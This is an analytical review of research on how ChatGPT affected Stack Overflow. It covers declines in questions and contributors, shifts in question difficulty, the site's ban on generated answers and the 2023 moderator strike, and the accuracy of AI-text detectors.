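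The estimate for questions alone is less certain. In the 2024 version, its confidence interval runs from a 20% fall to a 1% rise, so the data are compatible with no effect on questions. The drop in answers accounts for much of the overall result. Experienced users in particular cut back more on answering than on asking. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that a smaller audience made answering less rewarding, which would mean that part of ChatGPT's effect was indirect.

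### Testing the assumptions

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without ChatGPT, activity on Stack Overflow and the comparison sites would have changed at the same rate. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether activity changed at the same rate before ChatGPT's release.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did this week by week and found that the sites moved in a similar way. The estimate is also nearly the same with and without separate trends for each site, so a steady difference in growth between sites can't explain the result. A decline that was already speeding up could explain some of it, because the equation only allows for straight-line trends.

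*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) shows how badly comparing groups of communities before and after ChatGPT's release can mislead. On Reddit, a large discussion site, posts in six communities for casual curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities. The drop was statistically significant and looked like a clear effect of ChatGPT.

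They then repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates on which nothing had happened and found an average fall of 17.9%. These communities had been shrinking by about that much every year since at least 2017, and ChatGPT made no visible difference.

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that such drift could produce any of the published estimates, including the one for Stack Overflow. This goes further than their data, because they ran the test on Reddit and not on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had checked earlier trends on the sites they used, and ordinary drift doesn't usually begin two months after a new product appears and reach 25% by the fifth month. Ibrahim and Zaki also object, fairly, that a comparison with other websites can't rule out causes specific to Stack Overflow.

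Access to ChatGPT is a separate problem. People in Russia and China could reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and nobody knows how many did. Users of the mathematics sites could use it freely, and those who paid had the much stronger GPT-4 from March 2023. If ChatGPT reduced activity on the comparison sites as well, the method underestimates its effect on Stack Overflow. For example, if those sites had lost 5% of their posts to ChatGPT, a measured fall of 25% would mean a true fall of 29%:

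1 − 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.29

The results held when the researchers left out the Russian and Chinese sites. Generated answers that got past Stack Overflow's ban would also hide part of the fall in human posts. For these reasons the researchers call 25% a lower bound. These two errors would make the estimate too low, but if something else also reduced posting on Stack Overflow that winter, ChatGPT's effect could be smaller than 25%.

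### Visits and questions by topic

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used different comparisons and also found a decline. For visits, they took daily traffic to the 1,000 most popular websites from September 2022 to March 2023. They built a weighted mix of other sites whose traffic closely followed Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT's release, and used it to predict the traffic Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT.

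Actual traffic was about a million visitors a day lower than predicted, or roughly 12%. The weak point of this estimate is that the program had only about three months of data from before the release, so it had no data on how traffic to Stack Overflow normally behaves over Christmas, when many programmers are on holiday. This matters less for the late-March figure, which is also about 12%, according to a column Burtch and two co-authors wrote for Communications of the ACM.

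For questions, they compared the 50 most popular tags with the same tags a year earlier. Suppose one tag had 1,000 questions a week in autumn 2021 and 950 the following winter, a fall of 5%. A year later it went from 900 to 720, a fall of 20%. The estimated effect is

1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.16

or 16%. This removes seasonal changes and any decline that continues at a constant rate. Ibrahim and Zaki write that comparisons with the previous year don't control for long-running trends, but for this design that is true only if the trend changed from one year to the next.

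According to the column, the weekly number of questions per topic fell by more than 10%. Other researchers cite a drop of about 20% from the same study. The higher number may be for the later weeks.

Python, CSS, SQL and the data-analysis library Pandas were among the most affected topics, while Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Docker and the Java framework Spring changed little. A question about sorting a table in Pandas usually contains everything needed to answer it, and many similar examples exist online, whereas a question about a company's servers may depend on settings that only the company knows. The effect also tended to be larger for topics with more public projects on GitHub, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found with other methods.

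These are the main early estimates:

| Study | Measure | Comparison | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Posts per week, to May 2023 | Four less affected sites | 15% on average, 25% by the end of April |
| Burtch and colleagues | Visits per day, to March 2023 | A mix of other websites | 12% |
| Burtch and colleagues | Questions per topic, to March 2023 | The same months a year earlier | More than 10% |

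Staegemann, Rizun and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten studies in *How did the Emergence of ChatGPT Impact Stack Overflow?*, with estimates of the decline ranging from 2.6% to 25%. They attribute the gap between the 12% and 25% estimates to the longer period covered by the second. That is part of the reason, but the first is also for visits and the second for posts. Visits can fall less than posts because most visitors only read, and people who stop asking questions may still arrive through a search engine. The 2.6% estimate comes from the first version of a study whose 2026 version gives an average of 14%.

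### Why Reddit did not decline

Burtch and colleagues repeated the analysis for Reddit communities on the same programming topics and found no evidence of a decline. They think Reddit's "social fabric" explains the difference. People go to Stack Overflow for an answer, but on Reddit they also talk to others with similar interests, and a chatbot is a poor replacement for that.

The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure social ties. Other differences between the sites could matter just as much, such as Reddit communities welcoming opinions and open-ended discussion, while Stack Overflow used to close questions that invited them. The counts also cover all posts, including news and jokes, so a rise in posts about ChatGPT itself could hide a fall in technical questions.

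Ibrahim and Zaki's results suggest that the social explanation is less complete than it seemed. They examined 26 communities where people ask for information on subjects such as law, personal finance and computer problems. A good reply there is a fact or a procedure, which a chatbot can supply. Posts in these communities rose by 5.1% relative to 90 hobby communities in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. The confidence interval excludes any fall larger than 3.4%.

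The study also checked whether machine-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones. By 2024 and 2025, the share of machine-written posts had grown by only two to three percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones. A difference of about five points would have been needed to hide a fall of 8.3%, the smallest an earlier study had reported for Reddit.

The 3.4% limit is probably too strict. At the 66 earlier dates, when the true effect was zero, the estimates for these communities ranged from a fall of 12% to a rise of 10%. The usual variation could have hidden a modest effect of ChatGPT, though a fall like Stack Overflow's 25% would have been hard to miss.

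Even fact-based advice held up on Reddit, so Reddit's advantage may come from the platform as a whole, perhaps its looser rules or the ease of getting a reply, and not only from close ties within particular communities. This would also fit the complaints about Stack Overflow's culture. A strict site may keep its users while it is the only place to get an answer, then lose them quickly when an alternative appears. If so, ChatGPT and the culture caused the decline together, and there is no single correct way to divide the decline between them.

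### Did newer users leave first?

After ChatGPT's release, the average age of the accounts asking questions on Stack Overflow began to rise. Burtch and colleagues conclude that newer users were the most likely to leave. This is plausible because beginners ask simpler questions and have fewer ties to the site.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues got a different result when they grouped posts by how many their authors had written before:

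| Earlier posts by the author | Fall relative to comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

First-time posters declined least. The table groups users by posting history, while Burtch and colleagues measured account age, and someone can have a ten-year-old account and never have posted. Burtch and colleagues also looked only at people who asked questions, while the table includes answers. If a user who has answered hundreds of questions stops, that affects the table but not the average account age of people who ask.

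That may not fully resolve the disagreement, since many first-time posters do have new accounts. First-time posting may also have fallen less than newcomers' continued participation. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange sites in which the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half on the sites where AI answers best.

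### Why the early estimates don't extend to 2026

A 25% fall from the November 2022 level would leave about 82,000 questions a month, 84 times the actual number in September 2026. The early estimates measure the reaction to a free chatbot based on GPT-3.5 in its first months, and most of the decline came later. Annual questions fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

Running the same calculation on newer data wouldn't help, because the comparison sites no longer work as controls. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stopped at May 2023 because good models later became available in Russia and China, and models improved greatly at mathematics. If AI now draws people away from all five sites, the method would treat most of that effect as a shared trend and subtract it, so the estimate could be small even when the real effect was largest.

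Burtch and colleagues' comparison with the previous year fails in a similar way for the winter of 2023 to 2024, because ChatGPT was already available the winter before. Researchers could compare with 2021 instead, but then the estimate would include several years of other changes, such as a moderators' strike in 2023 over the company's AI policy and protests in 2024 against its partnership with OpenAI. These events were related to AI, but they are different from people asking a chatbot instead of the site.

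The cause of the decline has also changed. By 2026 a programmer may use an assistant inside the code editor that reads the error message and fixes the bug before the programmer has a question to ask. An estimate for ChatGPT alone would leave out the effect of these assistants.

The decline may now be causing further decline. When fewer people visit, questions take longer to get answered, so people have less reason to ask. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 hours in 2022 to 12.83 hours in 2025. A programmer who leaves because nobody answers may never have used a chatbot, even if chatbots are why the people who used to answer left.

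## Which questions and which contributors disappeared

Easy questions disappeared from Stack Overflow faster than hard ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that basic questions made up 33.5% of Python questions before ChatGPT's release and 6.7% three years later. The share of advanced questions rose from about 15% to 53.8%, but their number fell by roughly 86% because users asked far fewer questions overall. Occasional and newer users cut back first, and then experienced users left at a growing rate.

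### Labelling 54,600 questions by difficulty

Han and colleagues used Python questions from 30 November 2020 to 30 November 2025, covering the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after. The 662,894 questions were too many to label, so the researchers randomly sampled 30 from each day.

Four trained people sorted 324 questions into basic, intermediate and advanced, using published criteria. All four agreed on only 124 questions (38%). Han and colleagues checked a language model, Qwen3-30B, against those 124 and then used it to label the 54,600 questions in the daily samples. A second model gave similar results.

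The researchers kept only the unanimous cases, so they tested the model on the questions that were easiest to classify. It probably made more mistakes on the rest. Random mistakes would blur the difficulty levels equally every week without creating a trend, but mistakes that became more common over time could create one. Many people now have a chatbot tidy up a question before they post it, and *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found questions have become longer. If the model rates questions with long technical descriptions as harder, it could classify the same simple problem as basic in 2021 and intermediate in 2025.

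| Level | Before ChatGPT's release | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Advanced | about 15% | 53.8% |

The last column adds up to only 95.6%. The basic and advanced figures match 14 and 113 of the 210 questions in one week's sample, which would leave 39.5% for intermediate questions. For a sample that size, the margin of error is about three percentage points for the basic share and seven for the advanced share. The change is much larger than these margins and built up steadily over three years.

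Han and colleagues also measured the cyclomatic complexity of the code in the questions. This is a count of the separate paths through a program. A script that opens a file and prints it has a complexity of 1. Adding an `if` for a missing file makes it 2, and adding a loop makes it 3. The average complexity of Python code was stable in the year before ChatGPT's release and rose afterwards. Across the 13 languages with enough code to measure, average complexity ended up 4.9% above its earlier trend.

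The 4.9% rise in complexity is small next to the share of advanced questions, which more than tripled. The two needn't match, since a question about a server setting can be very hard and contain no branches. Some of the 4.9% may also come from people pasting in code that a model wrote. The complexity scores are therefore evidence that questions became harder, but weak evidence of how much harder.

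### Common topics lost ground

Language models should do best on subjects that many people have already written about. Han and colleagues therefore compared data-rich topics, which had many questions before ChatGPT's release, with data-scarce topics, which had few.

A program sorted the Python questions into 50 topics by their wording. The ten most common topics, which included loops, text patterns and extracting data from web pages, made up about 35% of questions at the start. The ten rarest, which included testing tools and the data systems Kafka and Databricks, made up about 8%. After ChatGPT's release, the common topics' share fell and the rare topics' share rose. The tags that users choose themselves showed the same pattern.

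A group of topics chosen for being rare tends to grow later, because some of them are new technologies that are becoming more popular. Han and colleagues accounted for this by repeating the analysis for 2019 to 2022, most of which was before any chatbot was available, and found no similar shift.

Some rare topics still grew for reasons unrelated to what ChatGPT could answer. The share of questions tagged for OpenAI's programming interface rose almost 19-fold, from 0.008% to 0.150%, because more people were building software with AI and getting stuck.

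### Interrupted time series, and a weak comparison

To see whether difficulty changed differently for common and rare tags, Han and colleagues used an interrupted time series, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did for programming languages. The method fits one straight line to the weeks before an event and another to the weeks after it. Kim and colleagues use it for user activity. For the share of basic questions, the equation is

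share = a + b × week + c × after + d × weeks since release + ε

Here a is the share at the start and b is the weekly change before the release. The variable "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, so c is any sudden jump. d is the change in the weekly trend, and ε is the remaining variation.

Suppose basic questions start at 36% and lose 0.05 percentage points a week. After two years, or 104 weeks, they are at 30.8%. On the same trend they would reach 23.0% after another 156 weeks, but if they lose 0.18 points a week instead, they reach 2.7%. The estimated effect at that point is

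(0.18 − 0.05) × 156 = 20.3 percentage points

Unlike difference-in-differences, this design has no comparison site. It extends the earlier trend in a straight line to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, so anything else that changed the trend around the same time looks like an effect of ChatGPT.

These are the estimated changes in trend, in percentage points per week:

| Level | Data-rich tags | Data-scarce tags |
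|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.13 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Intermediate | −0.14 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Advanced | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The estimated declines in basic questions are nearly the same for data-rich and data-scarce tags, at 20 and 17 points over three years. The table therefore doesn't support Han and colleagues' conclusion that the decline in easy questions is almost entirely on data-rich subjects. Only one of the estimates is statistically significant, but that doesn't make them significantly different from each other.

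The likely reason is a lack of data. The rarest fifth of tags made up about 0.2% of tag uses at the start. Stack Overflow allows five tags per question, so a weekly sample of 210 questions would include at most about two uses of these tags. A share based on two questions can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Unless the researchers labelled extra questions for this test, they could hardly have found a significant fall in easy questions on rare subjects even if there was one.

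In absolute numbers, most of the easy questions that disappeared were certainly about common subjects, but so were most questions of every kind.

The comparison of programming languages is stronger evidence that common subjects declined more. All 30 languages in the study lost questions, and those with more questions before ChatGPT's release tended to decline faster. The number of earlier questions explains 23% of the variation between languages, a correlation of about −0.48. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a similar correlation, −0.45, with the number of projects on GitHub.

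### Fewer hard questions too

According to the paper's abstract, "difficult questions increase regardless of data availability". That is true of their share but not of their number. Site-wide, the monthly number of questions fell by about 96% between November 2022 and December 2025, going by the earliest counts. For every 1,000 questions before, there were about 40 afterwards. If the Python shares apply to the whole site, they break down like this:

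| | Before | Three years after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| Basic | 335 | 3 | 99% |
| Intermediate | 533 | 14 to 16 | 97% |
| Advanced | 150 | 22 | 86% |

The three levels in the first column add up to slightly more than 1,000 because the paper's 15% for advanced questions and its averages for the other two levels total slightly more than 100%. If the share of advanced questions had started at 13% instead, their number would have fallen by 84%.

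For the number of advanced questions to stay level while their share rose from 15% to 53.8%, the total could have fallen by no more than 72%:

1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.538 = 0.72

People also posted fewer hard questions, though the decline came somewhat later or was smaller. Someone looking for hard Python questions would find about one seventh as many as in 2022, which weakens the popular idea that Stack Overflow is turning into a smaller site for experts.

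Han and colleagues themselves put the total fall at about 80%, well below 96%. They compared the number of questions at the end of 2025 with the number expected from the earlier trend, which was already downward. If questions fell from 100 to 4 but would have fallen to 50 anyway, the fall relative to the trend would be 92%.

This accounts for only part of the gap, though. For the fall relative to the trend to be 80%, the earlier trend alone would have had to reduce the number of questions from an index of 100 to 20 in three years. Continuing the earlier decline of about 15% a year gives 61 after three years, or about 42 if the site lost the same number of questions each year instead of the same percentage. The fall relative to the trend would be 91% to 93%. The rest of the gap may come from how Han and colleagues combined the 30 languages. If each language counted equally, small ones such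 as Prolog and Fortran, which declined less, would lower the average decline.

### Better questions, or just fewer bad ones?

Studies of the first months after ChatGPT's release also found that the remaining questions were harder or better. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow by 14.09% on average and by 27.88% by May 2023. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) still cites the 2.6% estimate from the first version of that study as a sign of the site's continued relevance, although questions had fallen by more than three quarters by December 2024.

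Xue and colleagues found that the average quality of questions rose substantially, for two reasons. First, simpler questions and those of low to middling quality were more likely to disappear. Suppose ten questions have quality scores from 1 to 10, with an average of 5.5. If the three worst disappear, the average rises to 7 even though nobody has written a better question.

The second reason is that the questions people did post improved, even after the researchers accounted for the ones no longer posted. They think people spent some of the time ChatGPT saved them on their questions. People who have already tried a chatbot's suggestions can also report what failed, as Stack Overflow asks them to do when they post.

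Using difference-in-differences, Gallea (2023) also reported in *From Mundane to Meaningful* that Stack Overflow questions became fewer, better documented and more complex within nine months of ChatGPT's release. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Neha Sharma of the Wharton School found that many routine questions seem to have moved to AI tools, while the more novel ones still needed people.

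Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that votes stayed stable, which doesn't contradict this. An excellent question about an obscure server fault may get no votes because hardly anyone has the same problem. But a claim that quality rose depends a good deal on how the researchers measured it.

The teams' agreement on difficulty is more convincing because they used different methods. But it doesn't show whether the same people began asking harder questions or people with easy questions left.

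### Occasional users and regulars

Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, divided people on Stack Exchange into casual, intensive and top users by how often they had asked questions before. Casual users asked about 18.2% fewer questions because of ChatGPT and accounted for most of the overall decline. The questions casual users still asked became more complex and more novel, while those of intensive and top users didn't.

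The researchers suggest that casual users take their easy questions to ChatGPT and bring the harder ones to the site, according to a summary of the study by Rotterdam School of Management (2025). Committed users may ask partly because they like the community. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which casual users with easy problems left and those with hard problems stayed. Xue and colleagues likewise found larger effects on the number and quality of questions among inexperienced users.

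Kim and colleagues grouped Stack Overflow users by their activity in the year before the release. Users with at least ten posts were "consumers" if 80% or more of those posts were questions, and "producers" if 80% or more were answers. About 95% of users had fewer than ten posts and belonged to neither group. The study runs to November 2023, and its main finding is that consumers "shifted from asking questions to producing answers", while producers answered less.

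The shift is smaller than it sounds, because the weekly averages seem to cover only people who posted that week. Consumers post at least four questions for every answer, so their starting averages of 1.64 questions and 1.10 answers would be impossible if they covered the whole group. Someone who stops answering drops out of such an average instead of lowering it.

The paper's own breakdown shows how many did stop. Before the release, 7,308 consumers answered at least one question. Of these, 4,506 never answered again in the study period, 2,802 carried on, and 611 others started. Multiplying each group by its average number of answers gives

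before: 2,802 × 2.77 + 4,506 × 1.83 ≈ 16,000 answers

after: 2,802 × 2.75 + 611 × 2.36 ≈ 9,100 answers

Consumers wrote about 43% fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release than in the year before. The average went up mainly because those who answered least stopped answering.

The grouping can also make people appear to shift towards answering when their habits haven't changed. Someone whose posts are normally 70% questions may happen to reach 80% in one year and count as a consumer, then will probably return to 70% the next year. Kim and colleagues assigned the groups using data that ended on the day of ChatGPT's release, so this apparent shift would begin on exactly that day. Repeating the analysis for an earlier date would show how much of the jump is due to this effect.

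They also report that producers increasingly asked about new topics. After the release, 3.34% of producers' questions had a tag that didn't exist before, compared with 1.90% of consumers' questions. Producers were therefore more likely than consumers to ask about new technology, but the figures don't show that they asked about it more than they used to, because nobody could have used those tags before the release.

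### Did the experts leave?

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months for a working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Ching found that high-reputation users left at an increasing rate. Less established users tended to leave first, but their departures didn't accelerate in the same way, so the gap between the groups narrowed.

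The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports this as the most skilled contributors leaving "disproportionately". That doesn't follow, because the rate at which experts leave can rise quickly and still be lower than the rate for other users. Suppose 5% of less established users leave every month, while the rate for experts rises evenly from 1% in the first month to 5% in the seventeenth. Out of 1,000 people in each group, about 418 less established users and 595 experts would remain after seventeen months. Experts would then make up 59% of the remaining users, up from half at the start, even though their monthly departure rate had risen fivefold.

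Ching's result is therefore compatible with the finding by Burtch and colleagues that newer users were the most likely to leave, and partly confirms it. The studies differ mainly in that Burtch and colleagues looked at who was still asking questions, while Ching looked at how the rate of leaving changed. Burtch and colleagues' data also end in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, which is too soon to see a gradual acceleration in departures among experts.

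The studies also define experience in different ways:

| Study | Groups people by | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | Age of account | Who asks questions | Newer users left first |
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Number of earlier posts | Posts | Down 8% for first-time posters, 15% to 22% for others |
| Xue and colleagues | Experience | Questions | Larger fall among the inexperienced |
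| Quinn and Gutt | How often they had asked | Questions | Down about 18% for casual users, less for others |
| Ching | Reputation | Departures | Less established users left first, then experts' departures sped up |

Users earn reputation largely by answering questions, so Ching's experts are mostly people who answer. But in Burtch and colleagues' data, someone with an old account who only asks questions would count as established.

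The small fall for first-time posters remains the exception, perhaps because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also counted answers.

Ching attributes the departures to "signal compression". When anyone can produce an answer that looks expert, a good answer no longer shows that its author knows the subject, so people who spent years learning it have less reason to write one. This is plausible for a site where reputation is public, but departure rates alone can't show why people left. There were also simpler reasons to leave. There were fewer questions to answer, and many regulars were angry with the company over its AI policy in 2023. The News International goes further than the evidence in concluding that AI, not the site's strict moderation, was the main cause.

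InfrastructureNews dates the faster loss of experts to 2022, but ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year. If experts began leaving faster before then, something else must have started it.

### What beginners may lose

Han and colleagues worry that beginners are losing a way into programming, because people have traditionally started with easy problems. Their study covers questions rather than learners, so this is an inference. A beginner who asks a chatbot about a loop may learn at least as much as one who asks on Stack Overflow.

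Stack Overflow's old answers are still online. Many of the missing basic questions would probably have been duplicates, and the site loses little if nobody asks again how to reverse a list. The gap is likely to be in newer software. Someone learning a library released in 2025 may find no public record of common beginner mistakes, because the people who made them asked a chatbot.

Easy questions also gave beginners something to answer. A student who learned about dictionaries last month can help someone who is learning about them today. Doing so gives the student practice in explaining and a few reputation points. Now that so few basic questions are left on the site, beginners have little chance to do this. Xue and colleagues found that Stack Overflow attracted fewer new users after ChatGPT's release and kept fewer of those it had. The shortage of easy questions could be one reason, though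 nobody has tested this, and newcomers may have found help elsewhere.

Han and colleagues also cite salaries from Stack Overflow's annual developer surveys as evidence. The extra pay for knowing a programming language fell more for junior than for senior developers in 11 of 17 languages. If the two groups were equally likely to see the bigger fall in each language, independently of the others, juniors would still see it in at least 11 languages about one time in six.

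## Stack Overflow's ban on generated answers

While many people stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow, others began posting ChatGPT's answers there. Moderators banned these answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. The ban still stands. Enforcing it depends on telling generated answers from human ones, and a dispute over how to do that led to a two-month strike in 2023. No study has cleanly measured the ban's effect on Stack Overflow, because the ban came so soon after ChatGPT's release.

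### The moderators' reasons

The moderators said they banned generated answers because they were often wrong, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*. The answers read well, and it often took a close reading by someone who knew the subject to spot a bad one. Users had posted thousands, faster than volunteers could check them. The moderators wrote that this had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure", according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*.

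If a user posts 20 generated answers in an hour and a volunteer needs ten minutes to check each one, the checking takes more than three hours. The moderators therefore banned all generated answers, and users could face sanctions even for a post that would normally be acceptable. The ban saves work only if generated text is easier to recognise than a wrong answer.

Stack Overflow moderators could go straight to a 30-day suspension. They identified generated answers using their own judgement and detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. The company let the volunteers who run each site decide whether to ban generated answers, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Many other sites in the network announced similar rules.

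### The instruction of May 2023

On 29 May 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop using detectors and to stop suspending people for generated content in general. The full text, which the company later published on Meta Stack Exchange, makes two arguments.

The first is that the detectors didn't work. The company had tried them on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly flagged 32% of these as generated, give or take six percentage points. Requiring several detectors to agree cut the error rate to about 12%, which the company still considered too high. Accepting a flag from either of two detectors raised it to about 50%. These figures fit together, since posts that both detectors flag should count only once:

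32% + 32% − 12% = 52%

The second argument is that detectors were unfair to non-native English speakers. The company cited research in which detectors misclassified 45% to 80% of such writers' texts. It didn't know its users' native languages, so it compared countries. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for generated answers as their share of activity would predict, users in India 1.75 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many.

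The country figures are weaker evidence than the 32%, because they rely on the assumption that people everywhere used ChatGPT equally often. One commenter on Meta Stack Exchange pointed out that some countries may have had more ChatGPT enthusiasts. People who find English difficult also have a good reason to let a model write for them. The company could have distinguished differences in use from mistaken flags by comparing countries on posts from before ChatGPT's release, when any difference in flags would have been an error.

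From then on, moderators could accept only the author's voluntary admission as evidence. Text obviously copied from ChatGPT, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend people who repeatedly posted poor answers, but had to give poor quality as the reason.

To the moderators, this effectively ended the ban. Few people admit to breaking a rule, and judging each answer on its quality meant going back to the slow checking that the ban was supposed to avoid. Critics on Meta Stack Exchange added that moderators also rely on judgement and patterns to recognise spam. Another critic objected that the company now demanded more accuracy from moderators than from the answers on the site.

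Keeping the rule private made matters worse. The next day, the company published a milder version, in which it asked for a "very strict standard of evidence" before moderators suspended a user. Moderators knew that the private rule went much further, but the public couldn't see it until July.

### How many flagged answers are human

Even a much better detector than the company's would have produced many false accusations if moderators had run it on every new answer. Take 1,000 answers, of which 10% are generated, and a detector that catches 90% of generated answers but wrongly flags 5% of human ones:

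- generated answers flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- human answers flagged: 900 × 0.05 = 45

The detector flags 135 answers, but humans wrote 45 of them, or a third. Human answers outnumber generated ones nine to one, so even a small error rate on human answers produces many false flags.

The result changes if moderators check only answers that already look suspicious, because more of those are generated:

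| Generated share of answers checked | Generated answers caught | Human answers wrongly flagged | Human share of all flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 32% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 32% | 8% |

The last two rows describe the same detector. With the company's error rate of 32%, people would have written three quarters of the flagged answers if moderators checked every answer, but only one in 12 if moderators checked only answers they already suspected and were right about 80% of them. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since the detectors were bad but experienced moderators may still have made few mistakes. The company's test on old posts couldn't settle this because it tested the software without the moderators.

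The company also mixed up two percentages. Its test measured the share of human posts that get flagged, but the company described the 50% result for two detectors as the share of flagged posts that could be human. As the table shows, these shares can be very different.

Checking several answers by the same user helps less than one might expect. As the company noted, a detector that misclassifies one of a person's answers is more likely to misclassify the others, because they share the same style.

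### The strike and the settlement

Moderators began organising on the chat service Discord on 1 June 2023, and the strike became public on 5 June with an open letter. Strikers stopped moderating, and many users stopped contributing. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, their spam-detection tool, and one user later reported noticeably more spam during the strike.

The strikers soon added the release of the company's June data dump to their demands, according to DevClass, a news site for software developers. The dump is a quarterly copy of the network's content that anyone can download, and the company had held it back while it looked for a way to keep AI companies from profiting from it. The strikers argued that people had contributed on the understanding that the content would stay free to share.

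*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) traces the conflict to a loss of trust in the company going back to at least 2019, when it dismissed a volunteer moderator. The paper draws on interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees, and an analysis of 2,070 messages from Meta Stack Exchange. Contributors complained that the company made decisions without them and communicated unclearly. In this account, generated answers created an emergency, but people went on strike because they no longer believed the company would listen. People with grievances are probably more likely to post on a policy forum, so the messages may overstate how widely users shared this view. Still, the gap between the private and public instructions fits this account well.

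The two sides reached an agreement in early August. The company withdrew the May instruction, and the staff member responsible apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. Under the interim policy on Meta Stack Exchange, moderators could act if an answer showed one strong sign of being generated or several weak ones. They didn't have to file evidence each time, but they had to be able to explain a decision if staff asked.

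The list of signs is secret. The company was willing to publish it, but the moderators' negotiators asked it not to, since people could use the list to avoid detection. One moderator called the signs common sense and said the work had changed little apart from the length of suspensions. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing how often the signs lead to a wrong decision.

According to DevClass, the company also agreed to keep providing the data dumps but reserved the right to add restrictions so that AI companies would have to pay. It adopted new rules for communicating with moderators and a procedure for cases where it seems to have broken its agreement with them. Some contributors had lost patience by then and continued moving to the alternative sites Codidact and TopAnswers, Wu and colleagues report.

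The ban was still in place in 2026, although the company has experimented with AI-drafted answers on other Stack Exchange sites. These answers stay hidden until people have checked and edited them, as DevClass describes in *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. Shin and Son (2026), in *LLMs Killed Q&A Stars?*, argue that newer models have partly removed the original concerns and that sites may need specific rules instead of a general ban. Accuracy is a weaker argument for the ban now than in 2022, but checking answers still takes more work than generating them, since a volunteer has to find the occasional wrong answer among many good ones.

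### Better detectors and SOGPTSpotter

Shin and Son also tested nine detection methods on Korean answers from Naver Knowledge iN, South Korea's most popular question-and-answer site. The five methods that work without training wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of human answers, and the one with the lowest rate missed three quarters of the generated ones. The four trained on the site's own answers wrongly flagged 1.5% to 8% of human answers. The company's figure of 32% was therefore believable for general-purpose tools in 2023, but detectors could achieve lower rates.

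SOGPTSpotter, by Ma and colleagues, is trained to detect generated answers on Stack Overflow. Most detectors examine only the suspicious text, but this one also uses the question. GPT-4 Turbo first answers the question in a deliberately machine-like style that is formal, thorough and wordy. The detector then measures how similar the suspicious answer is to this reference.

Ma and colleagues used 6,000 questions, each with three answers: the accepted human one, the reference and a second generated answer. To make the generated answers more varied and harder to spot, they changed the prompts and lengths and sometimes added filler words. A neural network turns each text into numbers, and the distance D between two texts is 1 minus their cosine similarity. For each set of three, training tries to reduce

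loss = max(0, D(reference, generated) − D(reference, human) + 0.6)

If the generated answer is 0.3 from the reference and the human one is 0.5 from it, the loss is 0.4, and training adjusts the network to widen the gap between these distances. The loss reaches zero once the human answer is at least 0.6 further from the reference than the generated one. After training, the detector labels an answer as generated if its similarity to the reference is above 0.5.

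The researchers kept back 600 questions for the test, each with one human and one generated answer. SOGPTSpotter classified 97.67% of the 1,200 answers correctly, compared with 80.25% for GPTZero, a widely used detector. The published rates work out to these counts:

| | Generated answers caught | Human answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SOGPTSpotter | 580 of 600 | 8 of 600 |
| GPTZero | 450 of 600 | 87 of 600 |

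Half of the answers in SOGPTSpotter's test were generated, a far larger share than on the site. If 10% of the site's answers were generated, about 11% of the answers it flagged would have been written by humans. If 1% were generated, humans would have written more than half of the flagged answers.

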